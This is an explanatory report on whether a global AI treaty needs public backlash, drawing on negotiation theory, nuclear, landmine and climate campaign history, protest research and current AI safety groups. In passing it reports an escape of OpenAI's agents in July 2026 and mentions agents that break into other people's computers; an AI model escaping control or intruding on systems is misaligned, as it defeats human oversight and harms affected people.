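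Putnam describes how a negotiator can win over some opponents by offering them something their own government could never have given them. At Bonn, the prospect of more jobs from faster growth abroad helped make an unpopular American oil policy acceptable.

The offer helps most when it wins over undecided groups. In India, these might be software companies that fear a limit on their own models, so exempting smaller models could do more than a gift of chips. In Nigeria, tools for clinics and farms might matter more.

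At the July summit in Geneva, Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. That month, the president of Rwanda and others launched a commission of heads of state, UN officials and technology executives that aims to bring AI to the 2.2 billion people still offline, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments with hopeful publics evidently want this kind of help.

However, they can get some of it without accepting strict rules. China offers training places, and neither the commission nor the American-led partnerships require a country to support limits on frontier models. If the third state in the example could get access elsewhere, its maximum would fall back towards 2.

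American companies also own most of the computing power, so Europe can't promise much access without them. If the American backlash fades, the example could therefore lose both the American vote for strict rules and the computing power that would persuade others to accept them.

### States where opinion counts for less

In countries where voters can't remove the government, a weak backlash may not be an obstacle. Putnam thought leaders insulated from domestic pressure can accept a wider range of agreements. If so, China's consent to an AI treaty depends mainly on what its leaders think of the risks and of American intentions, and doesn't require public protest.

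No government is completely free of domestic pressure, though. In 1930 the Japanese military, which did not answer to voters, had a special role in approving a naval treaty. In China, the armed forces, large technology companies and ambitious provincial governments could all resist limits on AI.

Leaders who face little public pressure can also break an agreement more easily. In a democracy, journalists, courts, opposition parties and campaign groups help to expose a government that cheats. Where these are weak, other countries have to rely more on inspections and intelligence, so an AI treaty with China would need stronger verification to be as reliable as one with a democracy.

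### Two earlier campaigns

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest American precedent for an AI pause. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and to let each other verify that they had stopped. As many as a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won 49 states in 1984.

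The movement then shrank. In 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Senate later approved it by 93 to 5.

This history supports only part of the argument about AI. A strong American movement could not produce an agreement while the Soviet leadership was unwilling, so pressure in one country was not enough. But agreement depended on a willing leader in Moscow, not on a Soviet mass movement. The treaty also came after the American campaign had faded, which counts against the idea that a fading backlash makes agreement impossible. Historians still disagree about how far the campaign pushed Reagan to negotiate.

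The campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines won a treaty without the United States. Six organisations founded the campaign in 1992, and in October 1996 Canada challenged other governments to sign a ban by the end of the following year. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban. Britain and France, which both made landmines, came to support it that year, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other countries. More than 120 countries signed the treaty in December.

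Few of those governments faced a domestic backlash over landmines. A fairly small network of campaigners, photographs of injured children and a few determined middle-sized states were enough to bring about a treaty. This suggests that AI campaigners in countries where most people are hopeful or undecided don't need to turn the whole public against the technology.

The landmine treaty is a less encouraging precedent for frontier AI itself. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do, but a country with no frontier developer gains little by promising not to train dangerous models. The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia still had.

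## What did public organising contribute to climate agreements?

Advocates of a global AI movement often cite the climate movement as a precedent. Campaigners probably made the climate agreements more ambitious than they would otherwise have been, but mass protest did little to bring them about. Governments adopted the first two climate treaties before the movement could hold mass protests around the world, and its largest protests came almost four years after the third, the Paris Agreement.

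### From Rio to Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, it set no targets or timetables for cutting emissions, but it committed its members to regular conferences, or COPs. Scientists had done most of the persuading, and environmental groups worked mainly as lobbyists. The US Senate easily approved the convention that year because it required so little.

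The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels but required no cuts from developing countries, including China and India. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Most of the organised pressure in Washington was against the treaty. An industry coalition spent about $13 million on advertising against it, and the main trade union federation also opposed it. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

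Other governments carried on and settled the remaining rules that year. The protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's 1990 emissions had joined. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions, so the others could reach the threshold without it only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

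At a conference in Bali in 2007, the United States objected to a widely backed proposal for specific emissions cuts by industrialised countries. A delegate from Papua New Guinea told the Americans to "get out of the way" if they would not lead. The United States eventually backed down, and the conference set 2009 as the deadline for a new agreement.

Campaigners had two years to prepare for the Copenhagen conference, and tens of thousands of people marched through the city. The talks still produced only a short accord, which the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted in the final hours. Several countries objected, so the conference merely "took note" of it. China and India would not accept binding limits, and President Obama could not promise more than Congress would pass. A climate bill had passed the House of Representatives by seven votes but later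 failed in the Senate.

The next big mobilisation came in September 2014, when organisers counted more than 300,000 people at a march in New York two days before a UN climate summit. "Our citizens keep marching," Obama told the other leaders. "We cannot pretend we do not hear them." In November he and President Xi Jinping announced national targets together. American and Chinese officials had been working on that deal since early in the year, so the march can't have started it, but it may have made the deal easier for Obama to defend at home.

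Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. The French authorities had banned the main march after the terrorist attacks of 13 November, but hundreds of thousands of people marched elsewhere. Obama could accept the agreement without asking the Senate, because each country chose its own target and had no legal duty to meet it. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that one sentence said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and got the word changed to "should". Bypassing the Senate avoided another 95–0 vote, but it also made the agreement easy for the next president to leave.

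The school strikes followed Greta Thunberg's protest in 2018. On 20 September 2019, people walked out of schools and workplaces in more than 150 countries, according to RealClearPolicy's *Evidence Says Climate Activism Could be Swaying US Opinion* (2019). The text of the Paris Agreement was already settled, but the strikers could still influence what countries promised under it. That December, every EU leader except Poland's committed to climate neutrality by 2050.

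In Germany, the link between campaigners and a target is more direct. Young campaigners, including the school-strike organiser Luisa Neubauer, challenged the country's climate law in court. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, and the government moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

### How organisers worked across borders

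Environmental groups founded the Climate Action Network in 1989, before governments began to negotiate the convention. It now links roughly 2,000 organisations in more than 130 countries. During climate talks, its members share information, agree on joint positions and publish a newsletter that delegates read. They also give a mock award, "Fossil of the Day", to the country they think has done most to block progress.

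The network's main advantage is that it has members both at the conference and in the negotiators' home countries. Suppose a minister promises tough targets in her parliament while her negotiators quietly try to delete them from a draft. A foreign campaigner hears about it from a friendly delegation, the newsletter reports it, and a group in the minister's country calls the newspapers. This tactic requires the blocking country to have a member group and a press free enough to embarrass the government, so it works better against Canada than against Saudi Arabia.

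The members of a network this large also have trouble agreeing on goals. Some groups thought the network was too close to governments and too ready to accept carbon trading, and they formed a rival network called Climate Justice Now! in 2007.

The campaigners' clearest influence on a treaty text is the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. It began with governments as much as with protesters. Low-lying island states feared that 2°C of warming, the usual goal, would put much of their land under water, and before the Copenhagen summit they demanded 1.5°C. Campaigners from richer countries took up the islands' slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", and scientists and lawyers from research groups helped the islands' tiny delegations argue for the goal.

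The Copenhagen accord kept the 2°C limit but promised to consider 1.5°C in a later review, which concluded that 2°C was not safe. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition of more than 100 countries, including the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits countries to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C.

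In return, the islands accepted a US demand that the decision accompanying the agreement rule out using its article on climate damage as a basis for liability or compensation. Governments asked the UN's climate science panel to study the 1.5°C goal, and in 2018 the panel reported that meeting it would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. The school strikers quoted that report, and many governments adopted 2050 as their target.

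Organisers also timed national campaigns to fall before summits. A leader about to face other leaders and the press wants something to announce, so a march shortly before a summit can matter more than one held months earlier. But at Copenhagen in 2009, the deadline and the crowds could not produce an agreement that China, India and the US Senate were unwilling to accept.

### The United States has left Paris twice

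As of early December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still belongs to the 1992 climate convention. It first left the agreement on 4 November 2020 and returned on 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle. President Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2025). No other country had left by then, according to Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026).

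On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and the UN's climate science panel, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The government gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, and the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date of departure.

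The second exit, from the convention, may be harder to reverse, because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's approval in 1992 would still count. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers and governors went to the COP31 conference in Türkiye in November 2026, where there was no official American delegation, and promised that the country would return "with humility". But only a president can bring the country back in, and the next one takes office in January 2029.

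The agreement has survived without the United States, but the US absence has done some harm. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that if the other countries keep their pledges, the world would warm by 2.6°C this century, 0.3°C more than a comparable UN estimate from a year earlier. Emissions growth slowed across the G20 in 2025 but not in the United States, partly because new AI data centres there used so much electricity.

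### What researchers can measure about protest

Researchers can't observe how the Paris talks would have gone without the marches, so they measure smaller effects, such as whether people worry more after a protest or whether places with more protesters vote differently. Germany's school strikes are especially useful for this because they were large and unevenly spread across the country. At their peak in 2019 they drew up to 1.4 million people, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*.

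Protest seems to raise concern about climate change slightly. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used a year-round German survey to compare 24,535 answers from the two weeks before and the two weeks after climate protests that made the evening news between 2016 and 2020. The share of people concerned about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points. The protests probably caused the rise, since it was largely chance whether someone was interviewed before or after one. Concern did not fall in any group, including people on the political right, and blockades of coal mines and roads raised it at least as much as marches did.

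The effect was about 1.4 points smaller for every ten points by which concern was higher before a protest. The study can't show whether a protest about AI would have a larger effect in a country where only a fifth of people are worried, because the weekly share of Germans concerned about climate change stayed between 65% and 95%.

Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of protests on votes in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*. They collected the dates and places of nearly 4,000 protests and used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people travelled to each one from every German county. In counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extreme difference, the Green Party's vote share rose by 0.76 percentage points more, about 5% of its average share of 15.4%.

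Places with many protesters may have been shifting towards the Greens anyway, so Fabel and colleagues used rain to estimate the protests' effect. Heavy rain kept some people at home on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, and the weather on one Friday should have no other effect on an election months later. Wet counties also had fewer protesters afterwards, and their Green vote grew less. Measured this way, the effect was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.85, so it could be close to zero.

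The protests seem to have influenced voting partly through families. They were linked to Green voting only among parents of children under 18, which suggests that teenagers too young to vote persuaded their parents. Turnout hardly changed, so the Greens gained mainly from people who switched party.

An earlier version of this research attributed about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021 to the strikes, according to Clean Energy Wire. That figure may be too low, because comparing counties misses any effect the strikes had on the whole country at once. Over 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment among the most pressing problems rose from about 10% to almost 60%. But Germany had also just been through two very hot summers, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the heat and the strikes.

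Politicians respond to protest more readily with words than with laws. Barrie, Fleming and Rowan (2023), in *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?*, matched climate protests in Britain to about 2.4 million tweets and 150,000 parliamentary speeches by 553 members of parliament. After a protest in their constituency, members posted slightly more about the climate, mostly on the same day, but did not raise it more in parliament. The researchers chose Britain because they expected an effect to be easy to find where the main parties agree that climate change matters and members depend on local votes. A German study found more engagement in parliament, according to a literature review by the Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds protest groups and so has an interest in the answer.

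Studies disagree about whether protest leads to new laws. The same review describes Jon Agnone's study of the United States from 1960 to 1998, in which each additional protest covered by the *New York Times* made environmental legislation 1.2% more likely. *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, by Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, covers many issues in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States over almost four decades. It found that parliaments passed relatively more laws on an issue when more people told pollsters it was important, but that protest had no direct effect. Protest did strengthen the effect of public opinion on laws about education, housing and unemployment, which affect people's lives directly.

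These results conflict less than they appear to. Agnone studied one issue in one country and counted only protests that a leading newspaper thought worth covering. Bernardi and colleagues measured how much attention an issue got, not how strict the laws were. If protest changes what people tell pollsters, as it did slightly in Germany, it can still affect laws indirectly.

Protest can also fail to win over people whose support a treaty needs. *Does Climate Protest Work?* describes a survey experiment with 1,421 Americans. Reading about a peaceful march increased support for the movement among Democrats and independents, while reading about civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Neither raised or lowered support among Republicans. Since the Senate rarely approves a treaty without votes from both parties, a movement that gains support only among Democrats does little to help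 a treaty get ratified.

Some effects of public organising may take decades to appear. In *Every Day is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) used the weather on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, to estimate the event's long-term effects. Places with unusually bad weather that day, where turnout was probably lower, had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, especially among people who had been at school in 1970. They also had more carbon monoxide in the air.

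*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 studies. It finds strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and news coverage, moderate evidence that it affects votes and what politicians say, and only suggestive evidence that it affects policy or emissions. Most of the studies come from the United States and Western Europe, so they provide little evidence about protest in India or Indonesia.

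One example in the review illustrates how little credit a single campaign can claim for a policy. In 2021 a group called Insulate Britain blocked motorways to demand better home insulation, and the British government later launched an insulation scheme. Researchers estimated a 10% chance that the protests had brought the scheme forward by about a year, according to the Commons Library, an Australian resource site for activists. That is an expected gain of about five weeks.

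### Worldwide support, and how far people underestimate it

Public support for climate action is broad in nearly every country. The Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022 included a survey on climate change of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Weighted by population, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. 86% said that people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89% said that their government should do more.

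The same survey asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would give the 1%. On average, they guessed 43%, 26 points below the true figure, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. People who guessed higher were also more willing to give. Each extra point in someone's guess went with a 0.46-point higher likelihood of saying yes. If higher guesses caused this difference, closing the whole gap would add about 12 points to willingness (26 × 0.46). But the effect may run the other way, since people who would give may assume that others are like them.

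Telling an interviewer you would pay is also easier than paying. Americans who said yes to the 1% question did give 43% more to a climate charity in a separate test. But voters in Washington State, where concern about the climate is high, rejected carbon charges in 2016 and 2018.

The UN Development Programme found similar support in the Peoples' Climate Vote, for which interviewers called more than 73,000 people on randomly chosen mobile numbers in 77 countries. According to UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* (2024), 86% also wanted countries to set aside geopolitical differences and work together on the climate. The table compares some national results with Pew's 2025 figures on AI.

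| Country | Want stronger climate action, 2024 | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93% | 50% |
| Brazil | 85% | 48% |
| India | 77% | 19% |
| South Africa | 77% | 30% |
| China | 73% | not surveyed |
| Germany | 67% | 29% |
| United States | 66% | 50% |

The numbers can't be compared directly, because one question is about what governments should do and the other is about how people feel. How the countries rank is more informative. Americans and Russians tied for the lowest support for climate action among the 20 large emitters for which UNDP gave figures, but Americans are among the most worried about AI. Indians strongly support climate action and are not very worried about AI.

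Even so, two-thirds of Americans wanted stronger climate action shortly before their government left the Paris Agreement for the second time. Broad public support does not keep a government in a treaty if few people vote on the issue. Worry about AI is also widespread in the US, but few Americans vote on it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate change and AI both invite free riding, in which each country leaves the burden to others. Countries in the Paris Agreement can set weak targets for this reason, and they hesitate to criticise one another for fear of drawing attention to their own failures, according to the Harvard International Review. A voluntary AI agreement would probably have the same problems. In both cases, powerful industries oppose strict rules, and the people who gain most are often not the ones at risk.

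One difference is that AI computing power is more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States together produce roughly 40% of emissions but hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so far fewer governments would need to agree on AI. But Kyoto came into force without the United States, and a frontier AI treaty that copied its rule, requiring members with 55% of the total, could not, because the American share of computing power is too large.

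Poorer countries also take a different position on AI than they did on climate. In the 125-country survey, 78% of people in the poorest fifth of countries said they would give 1% of their income for the climate, compared with 62% in the richest fifth. Poorer countries are generally hotter and more exposed, and they did little to cause the problem, so their governments had strong reasons to demand cuts from others. On AI, by contrast, poorer countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan are wary of limits.

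Harm from AI is harder to see and count than harm from climate change. The Kyoto Protocol could require a 5% cut in emissions because countries can measure them. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that AI has no equivalent of the thermometer, and success in AI safety often means that nothing happened. The closest measurable quantity is the computing power used to train a model, which is becoming a poorer guide as smaller models improve. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave campaigners a visible event, but a flood or a heatwave affects far more people directly.

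Cheaper technology also helped climate campaigners. According to Second Thoughts, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when it was written. Once solar power became cheaper than coal, governments could cut emissions even if they cared little about the climate. Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI. Companies still have some commercial reason to want reliable systems, since few customers would buy an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

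Other differences favour agreement on AI. Rebuilding the world's energy system costs trillions of dollars, while testing and monitoring AI models costs very little by comparison. This comparison applies only to safety measures, not to a cap on frontier models. Some heads of AI companies have also asked the UN for common rules, which oil companies were not doing in the 1990s.

The biggest difference between climate and AI organising may be time. Governments took 23 years to get from the Rio convention to the Paris Agreement, and the failure at Copenhagen delayed them by six years. At the pace the UN's AI panel reported, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would double 10 to 18 times in six years. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but if an AI movement took as long as the climate movement did, AI would be a very different technology by the end.

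Second Thoughts concludes from this history that campaigners should build organisations and relationships with politicians before there is a chance to pass anything. Its example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, America's largest climate law, whose details came partly from groups that had worked on climate policy for years. This preparation helped to pass the law but wasn't enough to protect it from a new majority in Congress, which in 2025 ended many of its clean-energy subsidies ahead of schedule.

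### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

The climate movement had members in most countries, broad public support and some of the largest protests in history. This was not enough to get a binding treaty past the US Senate or keep the United States in a voluntary one, and the world is still heading for well over 2°C of warming.

Governments did not need mass protest to reach a climate agreement, since they adopted the Rio convention and the Kyoto Protocol with little of it. But professional campaigners took part in every round of talks, so we can't tell from the history what governments would have done without them. The 1.5°C goal is the best reason to think the agreements would have been weaker without campaigners.

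The American votes are also relevant to how a "weak backlash" would affect AI rules. Climate treaties were hurt less by indifference abroad than by having too few committed voters in too many American states. In 1997 no senator voted against the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Support elsewhere kept Kyoto and Paris alive after the United States left. That support mattered a good deal because most emissions come from outside the United States, unlike most AI computing power.

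The island states' campaign is probably a better model for AI than the marches, because it needed only some skilled help and a few governments that expected to be harmed and had a vote in the negotiations, not millions of people. Barbados, where Mia Mottley wants a "kill switch" as a condition of buying AI, comes closest to that role so far. But sea level rise threatens the existence of some islands, and no government has yet said as firmly that AI threatens the existence of its country.

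## Is there a global movement on AI, and could one grow?

There is no global mass movement on AI yet. A few small groups campaign to limit frontier AI, nearly all of them in Europe, North America and Australia. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, people mostly organise against particular effects of AI, such as a data centre's use of water, and few call for limits on the most capable models.

### Who campaigns to limit frontier AI

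PauseAI comes closest to an international protest movement. It began in 2023 as an online chat group, and by mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month, according to da Rui and Fournes. Every chapter they name is in Europe or Australia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign was about the 2026 AI summit in India. Twelve chapters took part and supporters emailed representatives in fourteen countries, but PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia.

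PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, under a hundredth of what AI super PACs spent on the American midterms. In mid-2026 it had money only until October. Da Rui and Fournes said it needed about $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to expand, including new chapters in Asia.

Its largest protest took place in London at the end of February 2026. About 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and the organisers counted 500 over the day, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops, co-organised the London protest. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.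 Another group coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend.

ControlAI, which started in Britain, concentrates on politicians. Its staff brief lawmakers one at a time and ask them to sign a statement calling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) a threat to national and global security. By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed. The group also works in Germany, Canada and the United States, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

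In Canada, a single employee briefed more than 135 lawmakers between July 2025 and November 2026, as he describes in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). More than 40 now publicly support a statement on superintelligence. It asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the technology, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Few other campaigns outside the United States have won so many politicians' support for something close to a treaty.

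### Organising in Africa, Asia and Latin America

The march in Visakhapatnam opposed a $15 billion complex that Google plans to build there. GZERO Media notes that 71% of people in India think AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs. The marchers objected to the strain on their own water supply, and people can object to that while liking AI.

Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, had already won a concession from Google in a similar dispute. They campaigned from 2019 against a data centre that would have drawn on groundwater during a long drought. In 2024 an environmental court ordered the authorities to reconsider part of the permit. Google could still build, but it dropped the water-cooled design and said it would start again with air cooling.

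Workers have organised too. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or prepared training data for contractors of companies such as Meta and OpenAI met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. They wanted better pay, secure contracts and care for psychological harm from viewing violent material. In the Philippines, a network of call-centre workers campaigns for protection against replacement by AI. Hyundai's union in South Korea said in January 2026 that it would not accept humanoid robots in factories without a negotiated agreement.

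Digital-rights groups are also part of this activity. India's Internet Freedom Foundation tracks police use of facial recognition, Derechos Digitales studies how Latin American governments use AI in public services, and Paradigm Initiative, founded in Nigeria, campaigns on privacy and internet access in several African countries. These groups usually oppose governments that buy or use AI, and seldom campaign about the companies that train frontier models.

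Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, concluded in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* that civil society's response to AI was small and concentrated in rich countries. That is clearly true of campaigns against frontier AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* mentions only one direct protest about superintelligence in Asia, a hunger strike in India in 2025. It was one of a handful of hunger strikes held in India, Britain and California. But a good deal of organising takes place outside Europe and North America if disputes over water, work and surveillance are included. Nobody has a full count, and English-language coverage probably misses some of this organising.

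### Do politicians need a constituency?

PauseAI says politicians need public support to act on AI, and its best evidence is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes add a reason that has little to do with votes. Fournes used to work in finance, where fund managers lose clients if they lose money alone, but not if everyone else loses money too. Politicians face a similar risk if they warn about AI before their colleagues do. A visible movement makes the warning look normal, so even a politician in a safe seat may find it easier to speak.

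ControlAI's record is the best evidence on the other side. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) compares ControlAI's British campaign with earlier ones. Its authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest.

| British campaign | Supporters in parliament | Time taken | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125, of whom 93 at Westminster | 16 months | Briefings by about three staff | No law so far |
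| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents | No law so far |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | Letters from about 200,000 people | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, at 94 a year against 45. The gap narrows to about 70 against 45 if we count only Westminster, as Zero Hour did. Nearly half of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI's staff went on to sign. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website tools, and these led to an estimated five to ten signatures.

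Briefings are clearly more efficient than emails for collecting signatures. But the one campaign in the table that produced a law had a very large public following. It also had well over 100 staff and an issue that most politicians already accepted, so the letters alone don't explain its success.

ControlAI's supporters faced a harder test in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that this was not the right approach. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) describes bills with the same aim in Britain and the United States.

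PauseAI could reasonably say that this is the Bricmont problem again. But a government with a majority can also ignore a small share of parliament, whatever the public thinks. In 2025 and the months just before it, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

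Some sceptics think a few well-placed people matter more than crowds or backbenchers. In the discussion below da Rui and Fournes' article, a member of the French safety group CeSIA argued that whoever has contacts in the White House probably has far more influence. He pointed to the American administration's sudden ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public campaign had demanded. Fournes replied that a president can reverse such a decision overnight, and that industry has much more money to spend on access to top officials.

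Another objection is that PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China. One commenter guessed, admittedly without evidence, that persuading American policymakers is three times as likely to lead to a treaty as persuading Australian ones. A PauseAI volunteer replied that countries outside both camps, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore, could propose terms that neither Washington nor Beijing would have to treat as a surrender. If so, PauseAI's lack of Asian chapters is a more serious weakness than its absence from Washington, where other groups already lobby.

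### Could anyone keep a mass movement on course?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would do more harm than good. His main worry is that useful AI policy keeps changing while movements hold on to fixed demands. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be defending a limit that developers passed long ago. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. AI safety has no such measure, so a leader who changes the demand may seem to be betraying the cause.

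Leicht also expects other causes to take over. He predicts that people who join because they dislike technology companies or fear for the environment will outnumber those who care about losing control of AI, and their demands are easier to understand. Politicians may also dismiss genuine public worry as manufactured once they learn that donors paid for the organising. He thinks the Senate voted 99–1 to protect state AI laws partly because opposition to overriding them looked spontaneous.

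Some evidence supports the second worry. A founder of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to the London march because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". One participant disputes this. He says people at each table listed their concerns, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

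Violence could also discredit the whole cause. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack.

PauseAI tries to prevent drift through its structure. Chapters run their own activities but must accept a common charter, message and code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes also think a single demand is harder to hijack than a general complaint. A pause is less likely to go out of date than a specific limit on computing power, though someone would still have to define which systems it covers. Their strongest reply is probably that people angry about AI will turn to some movement anyway, so the choice is between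 this one and another.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups that each represent a real constituency. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-made sexual images of children. Having several groups would limit the damage any one of them could do, but it is unclear who would call for a treaty on frontier AI.

### Extinction first, or jobs, water and children first?

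Campaigners also disagree about which dangers to raise first with the public. Some want to start with human extinction, because it is the danger they most want governments to prevent. Others would start with harms people already notice.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated people most and was set at 100 on an index, where job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. These scores are relative, so they do not mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction. The ranking may also differ in India or Kenya, where nobody has run the same trial.

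The issues that alarm people can differ from those that move them to act. Other Social Change Lab research found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer.

John Sherman, an American campaigner whose main concern is extinction, told Transformer that the movement has to take "side roads" to that issue. He would start with parents worried about their children and people who live near data centres. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing supporters for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres have the same cause as extinction risk, which is that a few companies hold too much unaccountable power.

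A reader replying on Transformer argues for keeping unemployment separate from safety, since unemployment is a problem for governments to manage. The reader adds that organisers' usual advice to put the worst-affected people at the centre makes little sense for extinction, which would affect everyone equally.

Warnings about existential risk and warnings about immediate harms may compete less than either side fears. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But a campaign has limited time with a politician and can't press every demand at once.

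Some groups already change their message to suit the audience. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", begins with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. Its French chapter held demonstrations in three cities and brought in six partner organisations. The Australian volunteers keep returning to extinction when they talk to politicians, and ControlAI has won over British lawmakers with a statement that mentions extinction. This division seems sensible, as long as people who join over jobs know what else they are supporting. No study has followed these recruits to see how many end up backing limits on frontier models.

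### What Social Change Lab takes from climate groups

In a June 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab listed five things that successful movements tend to have: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. It found no AI movement at the time, and thought most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

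Some of that has changed. Worry about jobs is widespread, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of triggering event the article described. However, AI still has no equivalent of Greta Thunberg, and PauseAI's budget is tiny. The escape came when few countries had an organisation able to use it, the situation da Rui and Fournes had warned about.

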